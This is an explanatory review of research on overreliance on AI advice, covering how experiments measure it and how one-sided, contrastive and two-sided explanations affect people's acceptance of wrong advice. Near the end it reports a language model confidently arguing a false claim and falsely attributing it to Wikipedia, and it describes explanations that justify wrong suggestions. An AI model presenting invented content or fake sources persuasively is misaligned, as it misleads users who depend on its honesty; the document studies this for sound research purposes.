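# Contrastive explanations, cheaper checking and source attributions as remedies for overreliance on AI

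## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on AI means accepting wrong advice from an AI system. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts a program's mistaken diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting correct advice. Both errors can occur wherever an AI system recommends and a person decides, including in medicine, lending, teaching and any conversation with a chatbot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that language models make wrong advice harder to spot because they can present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as true content.

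The effect can be large. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer. When no money depended on accuracy, they answered more questions than a comparison group without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have kept some of them from correct answers they would have found on their own.

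Designers have usually responded to overreliance by having the system explain its answer. This often fails, so researchers have tried other designs. A contrastive explanation tells the user why the AI gave its answer instead of a specific alternative, such as the one the user had in mind. Some designs reduce the time and mental effort a user needs to check whether the answer is right. Source attribution ties the answer to outside material through a link, a citation or a quoted passage. Testing any of these remedies requires a measure that distinguishes better judgement from a general change in how much people trust the AI.

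### The four possible outcomes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) includes a diagram of the four possible outcomes when a person accepts or rejects an AI system's answer.

| | The user accepts the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

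Experiments measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that users accept, and underreliance as the share of right advice that they reject. The first share is calculated only from wrong advice and the second only from right advice, so one can change without the other.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 40 yes/no questions with the help of an AI that is right on 30 of them and wrong on 10. Anna accepts every answer, so she gets 30 right. Ben accepts 24 of the AI's 30 right answers and 4 of its 10 wrong ones. He gets 24 right by following the AI and 6 by overruling it, which also makes 30. Both are 75% accurate, but Anna's overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers she accepts, is 100%, while Ben's is 40%.

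The agreement gap is the share of right advice a person accepts minus the share of wrong advice they accept. Ben's gap is 80 minus 40, or 40 percentage points. Anna's is 100 minus 100, or zero, because she accepts all advice, right or wrong. A perfect judge would have a gap of 100 percentage points.

Overreliance alone is not an adequate measure. Suppose a third user, Carla, tosses a coin for every question and accepts half of the right advice and half of the wrong. Her overreliance is 50%, half of Anna's, but her gap is zero, like Anna's, because she has learned nothing about which answers to doubt. If researchers counted only the wrong advice people accepted, an interface that made them accept advice as rarely as Carla does would seem to remedy overreliance.

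### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants complete a series of tasks and an AI system advises them on each one. The researchers know the correct answers and randomly assign each participant an interface. For example, one group may see only the AI's answer, while another also sees an explanation. Because assignment is random, a difference in how much wrong advice the groups accept suggests that the interface caused it.

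Experiments can measure overreliance only if the AI is wrong often enough, so researchers plant errors. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked people whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Their model classified 98% of test cases correctly, so a session of twelve cars would have shown almost no overreliance. They therefore altered its input data to make it wrong half the time. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had their AI make four errors in every block of twenty tasks, with none in the first five so that participants would not lose confidence in it early. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed each participant four right and four wrong answers. Four of the eight questions were the same for everyone, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct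 judgement to encourage them to think.

In many experiments, participants answer twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure. The first answer helps researchers distinguish people who followed the AI to a wrong answer from those who would have made the same mistake unaided. When a person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share of cases in which they keep their original answer is called relative self-reliance. When a person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share of cases in which they switch to the AI's answer is called relative AI reliance.

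Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice is itself a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes users think before they can accept the advice. People who simply ask a chatbot skip that step, so two-step experiments may well understate how much they overrely.

Definitions also vary, even within the review. Its main text defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only cases where the AI led people to change a correct first answer to a wrong one, and divides them by all cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The same behaviour therefore gives different percentages. Of the 22 studies, 20 recruited novices, often for tasks unrelated to anything they knew, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working model.

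### Why trust ratings and accuracy cannot replace it

Raees and Papangelis argue against measuring reliance by asking people how much they trust the system, though asking would be easier, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. One user may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without ever having assessed its advice, while another may distrust a system and still have to use it. Neither rating shows what the user did in individual cases, which is where overreliance occurs.

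People's stated trust in an AI does not always match how much they rely on it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated a bad assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Across the experiments in that paper, ratings mostly did track behaviour. When they differed, the assistant's quality usually affected ratings more than behaviour, so people had noticed something that they failed to act on. People can therefore report healthy scepticism on a questionnaire while accepting advice as often as before. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about research papers that significantly lowered trust ratings without a significant change in reliance, but that comparison involved only 26 people and could have missed a modest change in behaviour.

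Overall accuracy is the more tempting substitute, and 16 of the 22 studies in the review reported it. Anna and Ben have already shown the trouble with it, and a little algebra shows when it bites. Let *p* be the share of tasks on which the AI is right, *a* the share of right advice that users accept, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept. In a yes/no task,

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

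Suppose an interface makes people more likely to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong, so that *a* and *w* both rise by ten points. The agreement gap, *a* − *w*, stays the same, but accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1) times ten points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by five points even though people's judgement has not improved. Accuracy is free of this distortion only when the AI is right exactly half the time, because it then equals one half plus half the gap.

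In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) state the same objection in words. A human-AI team can become more accurate either by adopting correct advice more often or by better distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice, and overall accuracy does not show which of these happened. Simple agreement rates have a similar defect because they count how often users agree with the AI, or switch to its answer, whether or not it was correct.

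### What ordinary explanations do to overreliance

A one-sided explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer and mentions no alternative. It may be a paragraph of reasoning, a set of highlighted words, or a list of the features that most influenced a prediction. The hope was that a bad answer would come with a visibly bad explanation, so users would catch the mistake.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an influential early test, went against that hope. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the human and the best human-AI team. In those studies, an explanation could appear to help just by persuading people to follow the AI, since that was the better policy anyway. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. Working with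 the AI improved results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Three years later, Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly summarized the literature as showing that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse, unless the interface also forced people to engage with the task.

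The tutoring study by Chen and colleagues shows the pattern in newer data. Ninety-five people, about half of them trained tutors and the rest crowd workers, judged whether a tutor's praise of a student met the standards for effective praise. GPT-4 supplied labels and, in some conditions, a written rationale. The table shows acceptance shares calculated from the published error rates. In the rows without AI, "accepted" means that people's answers matched GPT-4's advice, which they had not seen.

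| Group and interface | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 75% | 52% | 23 points | 70% |
| Tutors, AI label only | 79% | 66% | 13 points | 70% |
| Tutors, label and written reasoning | 84% | 75% | 9 points | 73% |
| Crowd workers, no AI | 78% | 54% | 24 points | 71% |
| Crowd workers, AI label only | 87% | 76% | 11 points | 74% |
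| Crowd workers, label and written reasoning | 89% | 80% | 9 points | 75% |

Written reasoning significantly raised overreliance and significantly reduced underreliance, but had no significant effect on accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words inline had no significant effect on overreliance or underreliance. The label alone narrowed the gap by ten points or more, while accuracy stayed the same or rose. Adding reasoning to the label narrowed the gap by another two to four points, a small difference that Chen and colleagues did not test. Without AI, people also made mistakes on more than half of the items the AI got wrong, so a good part of what counts as overreliance here reflects items that were hard for both people and the AI.

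Mishra and colleagues found something similar among 240 people who judged used-car prices with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Explanations made decisions more accurate by leading participants to accept more of the AI's advice, but didn't make them any better at telling good advice from bad. With an AI that accurate, accepting more advice is enough to produce the gain.

The results of Palod and colleagues are more ambiguous than their summary. Their participants, who were high-school graduates, worked on entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were meant to be too hard for them to check. When an explanation argued for the AI's answer, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 75%. Acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracy figures, rose from about 53% to 58%. Overreliance therefore increased a little, but so did the agreement gap,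 from about 8 points to 17. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is harsher than these results warrant, although 25 people per condition is too few to settle much either way.

Their preferred measure, "false trust", adds to the confusion. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest with no explanation, at 47%, compared with 44% with the one-sided explanation. False trust was lower with the one-sided explanation even though overreliance was higher, which is possible because the two measures have different denominators.

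Matschak and colleagues studied why explanations have such mixed effects. Half of their 200 participants saw which features had pushed the car-price model towards its output, and this half rated the system as more transparent. With trust and responsibility held constant, participants who found the system more transparent abandoned fewer right answers for wrong advice. But they also thought the system more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. Overall, greater perceived transparency was associated with more switches from right answers to wrong ones.

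However, the study randomized only whether participants got an explanation. The links between transparency, trust, responsibility and behaviour are correlations, and a person inclined to defer to machines might well score high on all of them. The correlation between getting an explanation and making harmful switches was 0.105, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of 200. The study therefore offers a plausible account of how opposing effects could cancel out, but no good evidence that explanations raised overreliance in this task.

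Some results are more favourable to explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations that listed the important features led people to adopt more right advice without making them worse at overriding wrong advice. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance and explanations added no further improvement. Raees and Papangelis likewise list explanations based on features or examples among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Overall, explanations often fail to help, but they do not always make things worse.

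Researchers explain overreliance in several ways. Buçinca and colleagues (2025), as discussed by Raees and Papangelis, argue that AI support often ignores what the user was thinking and so leaves open the gap in knowledge that the user wanted to fill. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute overreliance to the effort of checking. If verifying an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, many people will do neither and accept the answer. Another possible reason is that an explanation from the same system gives the user nothing outside that system to check against. This would fit the finding in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

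## Explaining why the AI's answer differs from the user's

A clinician has medication B in mind for a patient, but a decision-support program recommends medication A. An ordinary explanation would list the merits of A, and the clinician could agree with all of them and still not know why B is the worse choice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that an explanation should start from the answer the user would probably have given. Here, it would include the reasons for choosing B, which is commonly used and has a short course of treatment, followed by the reason to prefer A, which is less likely to interact with the drugs this patient already takes.

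The idea comes from philosophy, where it belongs to a debate about what people want to know when they ask why something happened.

### Fact and foil

When famine strikes India, a peasant may blame the drought while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. The philosopher Peter Lipton uses this example in *Making a Difference* to show that two people can explain the same event differently without either being mistaken. The peasant is explaining why there is famine this year rather than in other years, while the official is explaining why it is in India rather than in other countries. Lipton introduced the term "fact" for the event that happened and "foil" for the alternative it is compared with.

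Lipton's rule for answering such a question is to cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, a sprinter's steroid use explains why he beat a clean rival, but not why he beat one who also took steroids.

Lipton argues that the foil matters, even though the sprinter's victory implies that everyone else lost. What explains the victory over one rival may not explain the victory over another, as the steroids example shows. Similarly, when an AI recommends medication A because "it relieves the patient's symptoms", the reason may be true and relevant but useless to a clinician who knows that B relieves them too.

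*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought research on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences to the attention of AI researchers. Its running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. The program can explain why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle by saying that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Without a foil, the alternative answer used for comparison, it would have to go through legs, stinger, eyes and wings. A contrastive explanation can therefore be shorter and still complete. A person who names a foil also reveals what they don't understand. Miller adds that printing two full explanations, one for each answer, provides neither advantage, because the user still has to find the difference.

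### Do people who ask "why P?" mean "why P rather than Q?"

Most of the authors Miller surveys think that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they mention no alternative. Their main reason is that people tend to ask why when something surprises them, and the implied alternative is what they expected instead. The psychologist Denis Hilton (1991) argues that changing the unspoken contrast changes what the question means. If someone asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951, one might answer that in 1945 it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. That answer wouldn't help someone who wondered why the United States used the bomb instead of invading Japan.

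The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. A person may be curious about how some fact fits into the world, with no rival outcome in mind. A good answer then traces the chain of causes that led to the fact. Treating "not P" as the foil would save the general claim, but Lipton showed that answering "why P rather than not P?" means giving all the causes of P, so the answer is no shorter.

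A designer of AI explanations doesn't need to settle this dispute. The remedy only requires that users who expected a different answer want to know what was wrong with it, which is hard to doubt. But it can't help people who ask a chatbot a question because they have no idea of the answer, since they have no foil. Such people are probably among the most likely to accept whatever they get.

Even when users have an alternative in mind, the system must find out what it is. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The questioner might be wondering why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door for her. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. Listeners usually guess which alternative is meant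 from context and tone of voice. A program often has neither, and Miller concedes that getting the alternative from the user may be difficult or even infeasible.

A guess that is good for people in general may still be wrong for a particular user. An explanation may also fill a gap in the user's knowledge without making them better at rejecting bad advice, especially if that gap isn't the one that matters. Buçinca and colleagues built a system and ran an experiment that bear on all of these steps.

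### How the system builds a contrast

Participants had to choose the best of seven forms of exercise for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors and in a group. The AI suggests pilates, but many people would choose resistance training.

The system has four modules. The first, the *task model*, produces the AI's answer, which is the fact. An expert in kinesiology, the science of human movement, picked the best exercises for twelve fictional people. The task model is a simple linear model that learned from 322 pairwise comparisons based on those picks how much weight the expert gave to intensity, each fitness goal and each preference. When tested on a person left out of its training, it identified the exercise the expert preferred in 86% of pairs.

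The second module, the *human model*, supplies the foil by predicting what an ordinary person would answer. It has the same structure as the first module, but its weights come from the choices of 20 crowd workers, who each chose exercises for five people. It ordered pairs of exercises correctly 69% of the time. When its top prediction was the correct answer, the system used its second, so the foil was always the most likely wrong answer. Earlier systems usually used the AI's own second-ranked option as the foil. Buçinca and colleagues found that the two methods produced different foils in a little over a third of cases.

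The third module, the *contrast module*, works out where the two exercises differ:

Δ = *w* ∘ *g*(*x*, fact) − *w* ∘ *g*(*x*, foil)

Here *x* is the person, *g* is a list of scores for how well an exercise suits that person in each respect, *w* is the list of the expert's weights, and ∘ means multiplying two lists item by item. Δ is a list with one number for each respect, because the products are not added up. Each number is positive if the fact is better in that respect, negative if the foil is better, and zero if they tie.

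The weights and scores below are invented to show the calculation for Natalie.

| Respect | Expert's weight | Pilates (fact): score and product | Resistance training (foil): score and product | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds muscle | 2 | 0.5 → 1 | 1 → 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 1 → 3 | 0 → 0 | +3 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| In a group | 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 4 | +2 |

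Pilates is better than resistance training for flexibility but worse for building muscle. The explanation can leave out the indoor setting and the group because they are equally good reasons to choose either exercise.

The fourth module, the *presentation module*, uses GPT-4 to turn this into prose. GPT-4 receives Natalie's description, the names of the two exercises, and the respects in which each is better. It is instructed to concede the foil's advantages in the first sentence and then give reasons only where the fact is better. It also adds common knowledge that a reader needs, such as that pilates lengthens muscles. Natalie reads that resistance training may build more muscle but that pilates does more for her flexibility. The one-sided explanation of the same advice covers intensity, goals and preferences and never mentions resistance training.

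In this design, GPT-4 is told which exercise is better in each respect, but not by how much. This matters for overreliance because every sentence in an explanation could be true without revealing that the advice is wrong. Suppose the expert's weight for building muscle were 8 instead of 2. Resistance training would then score 10 and pilates 9, so pilates would be the wrong advice. But pilates would still be better for flexibility and worse for building muscle, so a system that wrongly recommended it would give GPT-4 the same information as before. A user could detect the mistake only by already knowing how much each goal should count.

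### What the experiment found

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and analysed the results of 628. Participants first answered five questions without AI, then fourteen in one of five conditions, then another five without AI. One group had no AI at any stage. A second saw the AI's suggestion with a one-sided explanation. A third saw the suggestion contrasted with a foil from the human model, and a fourth saw it contrasted with a randomly drawn foil. The last group answered each question before seeing any advice, and the system then used their answer as the foil. When their answer agreed with the AI's, they got a one-sided explanation instead.

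The AI was simulated so that the researchers could control its mistakes. It was right on ten of the fourteen questions, or 71.4%. Unaided people are right about 30% of the time on this task.

The study measured learning and overreliance separately. Learning was the share of correct answers on the last five questions, which participants answered without the AI, adjusted for their performance on the first five. Overreliance was measured in the middle block, where the AI made four wrong suggestions.

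| Condition | Later unaided score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Some people saw explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with the one they were predicted to give. On a five-question test afterwards, without AI help, they did significantly better than people who had seen one-sided explanations, scoring 0.47 against 0.39. The difference is modest, at less than half a question, but it came from only fourteen short explanations. The one-sided group did not differ significantly from the group that had worked without AI.

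The comparisons with the no-AI group need some caution. After the experiment, the researchers dropped participants in the AI conditions who scored below 20%, because they might have misunderstood the task. They don't say they applied this rule to the no-AI group. Removing weak performers from only some groups would make those groups look better, although the adjustment for earlier scores should reduce the problem. The comparison between contrastive and one-sided explanations is more reliable because the rule applied to both groups.

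Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance, as participants accepted 58% of the wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. The uncertainty around the difference is small enough to rule out a large effect in either direction, but not a small one. On questions where the AI was wrong, people without AI were right 29% of the time and participants with AI only 14%, so the advice roughly halved their chances of answering correctly.

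The paper does not report how much right advice participants accepted, but its other figures allow an estimate. People with AI answered about 56% of the fourteen questions correctly, or nearly eight. Only about half a correct answer can have come from the four questions where the AI was wrong, so a little over seven came from the ten where it was right. They therefore accepted roughly 73% of right advice and 57% of wrong advice, an agreement gap of about 16 points. Contrastive explanations did not visibly widen this gap. Accuracy during the advice was 56% with a predicted foil and 58% with a one-sided explanation, a difference too small to be significant. Since overreliance was equal, acceptance of right advice must have been about equal too.

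A participant who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 71%, well above any group's score. So participants lost more by rejecting right advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice. Judging the designs by accuracy would therefore favor one that got people to accept all advice, right or wrong.

### Why people learned but did not resist bad advice

The way the experiment produced its errors may be part of the answer. To make the AI's mistakes plausible, the researchers replaced the correct suggestion with the wrong answer that the human model ranked highest. The foil then became the human model's next-ranked answer, which was also wrong. So whenever the AI erred, participants with a predicted foil compared two wrong answers, and the right one was among the five exercises that the explanation did not mention.

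Suppose boxing is best for a participant, but the AI suggests swimming and the foil is bicycling. The participant reads why swimming is better than bicycling. Even if that comparison is sound, it steers them away from boxing. Buçinca and colleagues give this as the reason showing two options did not reduce overreliance, although some earlier work on second opinions had suggested it might. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the foil were the correct answer. That case matters most for overreliance, because a user who is right when the AI is wrong needs a reason to keep their answer.

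For participants who answered first, the AI's explanation contrasted its answer with theirs, and some of them must have been right when the AI was wrong. If their first answers were about as good as those of people without AI, that would have happened in almost three of every ten cases where the AI was wrong. In those cases, the system gave reasons for preferring its wrong answer to the participant's right one. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that replying so directly to a participant's choice is unusually persuasive, and that it cancelled the protection that answering first had given people in earlier experiments. The 59% overreliance rate fits that suspicion but can't confirm it, because it combines participants who started out right with those who started out wrong.

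Miller distinguishes an explanation, which helps someone understand what caused a decision, from a justification, which argues that the decision is good. On the questions the AI got wrong, its suggestion came from the model of ordinary people's answers, but the system still chose its reasons by the expert's weights. Participants were therefore reading a justification unrelated to how the system reached its suggestion. Such a justification can be written for nearly any answer that has at least one advantage over its rival.

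Participants may also have learned too little, or too late, for the learning to reduce their overreliance. Overreliance was measured during the same fourteen questions in which they were learning, so the figure includes early questions, when they could have learned almost nothing yet. Even at the end, they scored only 47% unaided, while the AI was right 71% of the time, so deferring to it when they disagreed was often sensible. To reject only its bad advice, they would have needed to know on which questions their new knowledge was better than the AI's.

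A further block of questions in which the AI returned and made new mistakes would have shown whether the people who learned most had become better at catching them. Without that test, the link between learning and appropriate reliance is plausible but unproven. The explanations in this study also contained true facts about exercise even when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A contrastive explanation with false facts might teach those just as well, a risk that Buçinca and colleagues raise.

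### Whether the foil has to be the user's own

If contrasts work because they address what the user was thinking, a predicted foil should do better than a random one. Users later scored 0.47 unaided after seeing predicted foils and 0.41 after random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because a random exercise was seldom absurd, since most of the seven would meet at least some of a person's needs. A random drug from a hospital's whole stock would make a much worse foil.

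The theory has a second problem. A participant's own answer is the perfect foil, since the system doesn't have to guess it, but the group that got this foil scored 0.43 afterwards. That was not significantly different from the score with a predicted foil, nor significantly better than the score with one-sided explanations. The comparison is not clean, because these participants also saw their advice later and got a one-sided explanation whenever they already agreed with the AI. Still, if matching the individual user mattered most, this group should have scored highest.

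The human model also may not have predicted individual users well. The crowd workers whose answers trained it often disagreed about the same fictional person, and on average they were right only 30% of the time. The model, which pooled their answers, was right 60% of the time. Pooling kept what their choices had in common but lost many of their individual mistakes, which a foil should anticipate. Buçinca and colleagues propose training a separate model for each user. A hospital could instead take the foil from its clinical guidelines, on the assumption that its doctors know them.

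There is some evidence that the foils gave participants ideas they didn't already have. When participants rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the foil if the interface had shown it to them. They chose random foils about as often as predicted ones, though we would expect them to choose predicted foils more often if those had matched what they were already thinking. The interface introduced both kinds as the exercise that "many people" would choose, although this claim had no basis for the random foils, and some participants may have chosen a foil because they thought it was popular.

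The predicted foils in this experiment were always wrong answers, so participants who were drawn to them were drawn to a mistake. Similarly, a deployed system that shows users a common misconception in order to correct it may persuade some of them that the misconception is true.

The benefit was also uneven. Before the tasks, participants filled in a short questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing new evidence against one's own beliefs and taking other opinions seriously. With one-sided explanations, high scorers later got 40% right on their own and low scorers got 38%. With a predicted foil, the figures were 52% and 42%, a gain of about twelve points for the more open-minded and four for the rest. The published analysis compares the two groups within each condition but doesn't test whether one gained more from the change of design, so these figures are suggestive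 at best. How much participants enjoyed thinking hard, measured by a separate questionnaire, made almost no difference.

### Learning without a recommendation

Buçinca and colleagues measured learning because of a discouraging earlier result. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. In the first, participants saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing. They made better decisions than people without help but learned nothing from the explanations, even though these contained reusable facts about food. In the third, participants saw only the explanation and had to work out the decision themselves. They made better decisions and also learned.

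Gajos and Mamykina's interpretation is that people engage more deeply with an explanation when they need it to reach an answer, because someone who already has the answer can skip the reasoning. This is close to the view that overreliance comes from the effort of checking, and it suggests giving people the explanation without the recommendation.

In the exercise study, participants learned more when the content of the explanation changed, even though the AI's recommendation was still on the screen and they could have copied it as easily as before. Contrastive explanations are therefore attractive wherever a system has to recommend something, as a diagnostic program usually does. However, the two studies differ in task and materials, so we can't tell from their results which change teaches people more.

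The usual measure of overreliance cannot be calculated when the AI gives no recommendation, because there is no wrong advice to accept, so designs with and without a recommendation cannot be compared on it. An explanation can still mislead, for example by mentioning only the sugar in two meals that differ mainly in salt. To find out whether withholding the answer protects people from misleading explanations, researchers would have to plant errors in the explanations and count the bad decisions that follow.

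### Do people like contrastive explanations?

Miller expected ordinary people to find contrastive explanations more intuitive and more valuable than complete ones. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysing survey answers from 698 people. Each participant read about one AI decision concerning themselves: a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, a good or bad medical result, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. They then ranked six styles of explanation. One was complete, giving all the factors. Three compared the participant with someone who had the opposite outcome, with their own earlier situation, or with a hypothetical version of themselves. The other two compared them, in different ways, with people who had the same outcome.

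Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness and general preference. They found its important information harder to pick out, but said it helped them most to understand the decision. This is evidence against the claim that people find full explanations too burdensome.

The ranking varied with the situation. People who were refused a loan preferred to hear what would have got it approved, or how they differed from a successful applicant. People who were going to arrive late rated a comparison with their usual journey without snow about as highly as the complete explanation. In written comments, thirteen people said they wanted no comparisons at all, and others objected specifically to being compared with other people, partly because everyone's circumstances are different.

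These results do not contradict the exercise study, because the two studies used different contrasts. Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish asking why a thing has one property rather than another, why it differs from some other thing, and why it differs from how it was before. Natalie's case is of the first kind (why pilates for her rather than resistance training?). Two of the explanation styles in the survey are of the other kinds (why did I not get the loan when that applicant did, and why am I late today when I was on time yesterday?). Miller's formal model in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) also makes this distinction, defining "why P rather than Q?" and "why P but Q?" separately. None of the survey's explanations was designed to predict the answer a participant had in mind and explain what was wrong with it.

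The survey also measured only opinions. Participants imagined receiving a decision from a system that the instructions described as reliable and accurate. They never had to accept or reject anything, so Ahn and colleagues could not have observed overreliance. Ahn and colleagues recommend that future studies also measure accuracy and actual understanding.

Buçinca and colleagues measured both participants' opinions and their behaviour, and the two often diverged. Participants who saw a contrast before deciding, whether the foil was predicted or random, felt more autonomous than those who got one-sided explanations, and about as free to choose as people who had no AI. Yet they accepted wrong suggestions just as often as the one-sided group. Participants who answered first and then read why the AI disagreed felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than those who saw the contrast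 beforehand, though they performed about as well on every measure.

People who felt more competent had not learned more, and neither had people who found the task more mentally demanding. Across all the groups with AI, people who felt more connected to it, as measured by a scale that included trust, were somewhat more accurate but also somewhat more likely to accept its mistakes. Both results would be expected if these people simply agreed with the AI more often, since it was right 71% of the time.

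## Arguments on both sides, counterfactuals and second opinions

The contrastive explanations in the exercise study compared two answers but always supported the AI's answer. Researchers also use "contrastive" for designs that can give users a reason to doubt the AI. These designs differ widely in what they show the user.

Suppose an AI system rates a stroke patient's range of movement as full, based on a video of her lifting a cup to her mouth, and a therapist has to decide whether to agree. A two-sided explanation would give him an argument that the movement is full and an argument that it is limited, and he could compare both with the video. A counterfactual explanation would describe a change in the input that would have changed the rating, for example that the AI would have rated the movement as limited if her elbow had bent less. This describes the AI rather than the patient, but it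 can still expose a mistake, because a therapist who finds the AI's cut-off for the elbow absurd has grounds to distrust the rating. A second opinion only provides another answer, so if a colleague rates the movement as limited without explaining why, the therapist learns only that she disagrees.

### Two arguments about one claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of two-sided explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They paid 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Half of each worker's claims were true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had used Wikipedia to compose statements that would fool other people.

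There were five groups of 16 participants. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search system. The third read a one-sided explanation, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave a verdict and argued for it. The fourth got both this explanation and the paragraphs. The fifth read two arguments by the model, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, without a separate verdict. The model based both kinds of explanation on the same ten paragraphs, and its one-sided verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

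| What participants saw | Accuracy where the model's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 29 points |

When the model's verdict on a true/false claim is wrong, anyone who also answers wrongly has given the same answer as the model. An accuracy of 35% on those claims therefore means overreliance of 65%, and the agreement gap can be calculated from the two accuracy columns. Three of the groups never saw the verdict, so their gap compares their answers with verdicts that other people saw.

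One-sided explanations made participants less accurate on the claims the model got wrong than no explanation did. Two-sided explanations largely fixed this, significantly reducing agreement with wrong verdicts from 65% to 44%. But they also significantly reduced accuracy on the claims the model got right, from 87% to 73%. The agreement gap, which is the difference between agreement with right and wrong verdicts, rose by seven points. With 16 people per group, the standard error of that change is about nine or ten points, based on the published spread of individual scores, so the rise could easily be chance.

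Two-sided explanations also did not significantly outperform the plain Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with the passages was about the same where the model was wrong and slightly higher where it was right. But participants took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation.

Whether two-sided explanations work better than one-sided ones depends on how accurate the model is. Compared with one-sided explanations, they raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when the model's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the verdict was right. If those figures stayed the same for other models, two-sided explanations would improve overall accuracy only with a model that was right less than 60% of the time. The model tested was right 78% of the time, and overall accuracy works out at about 69% for the two-sided group, compared with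 74% for the one-sided group. The more accurate the model, the worse a choice two-sided explanations become, unless accepting a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

### Why people lost good advice

Someone who reads a one-sided explanation can copy its verdict. With two arguments and no verdict, participants had to decide which to believe, and the model could write a convincing argument for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He ranked fifth, and the model gave the correct rank in its argument against the claim. In its argument for the claim, the model just as confidently attributed the third-place ranking to Wikipedia, and some participants believed it.

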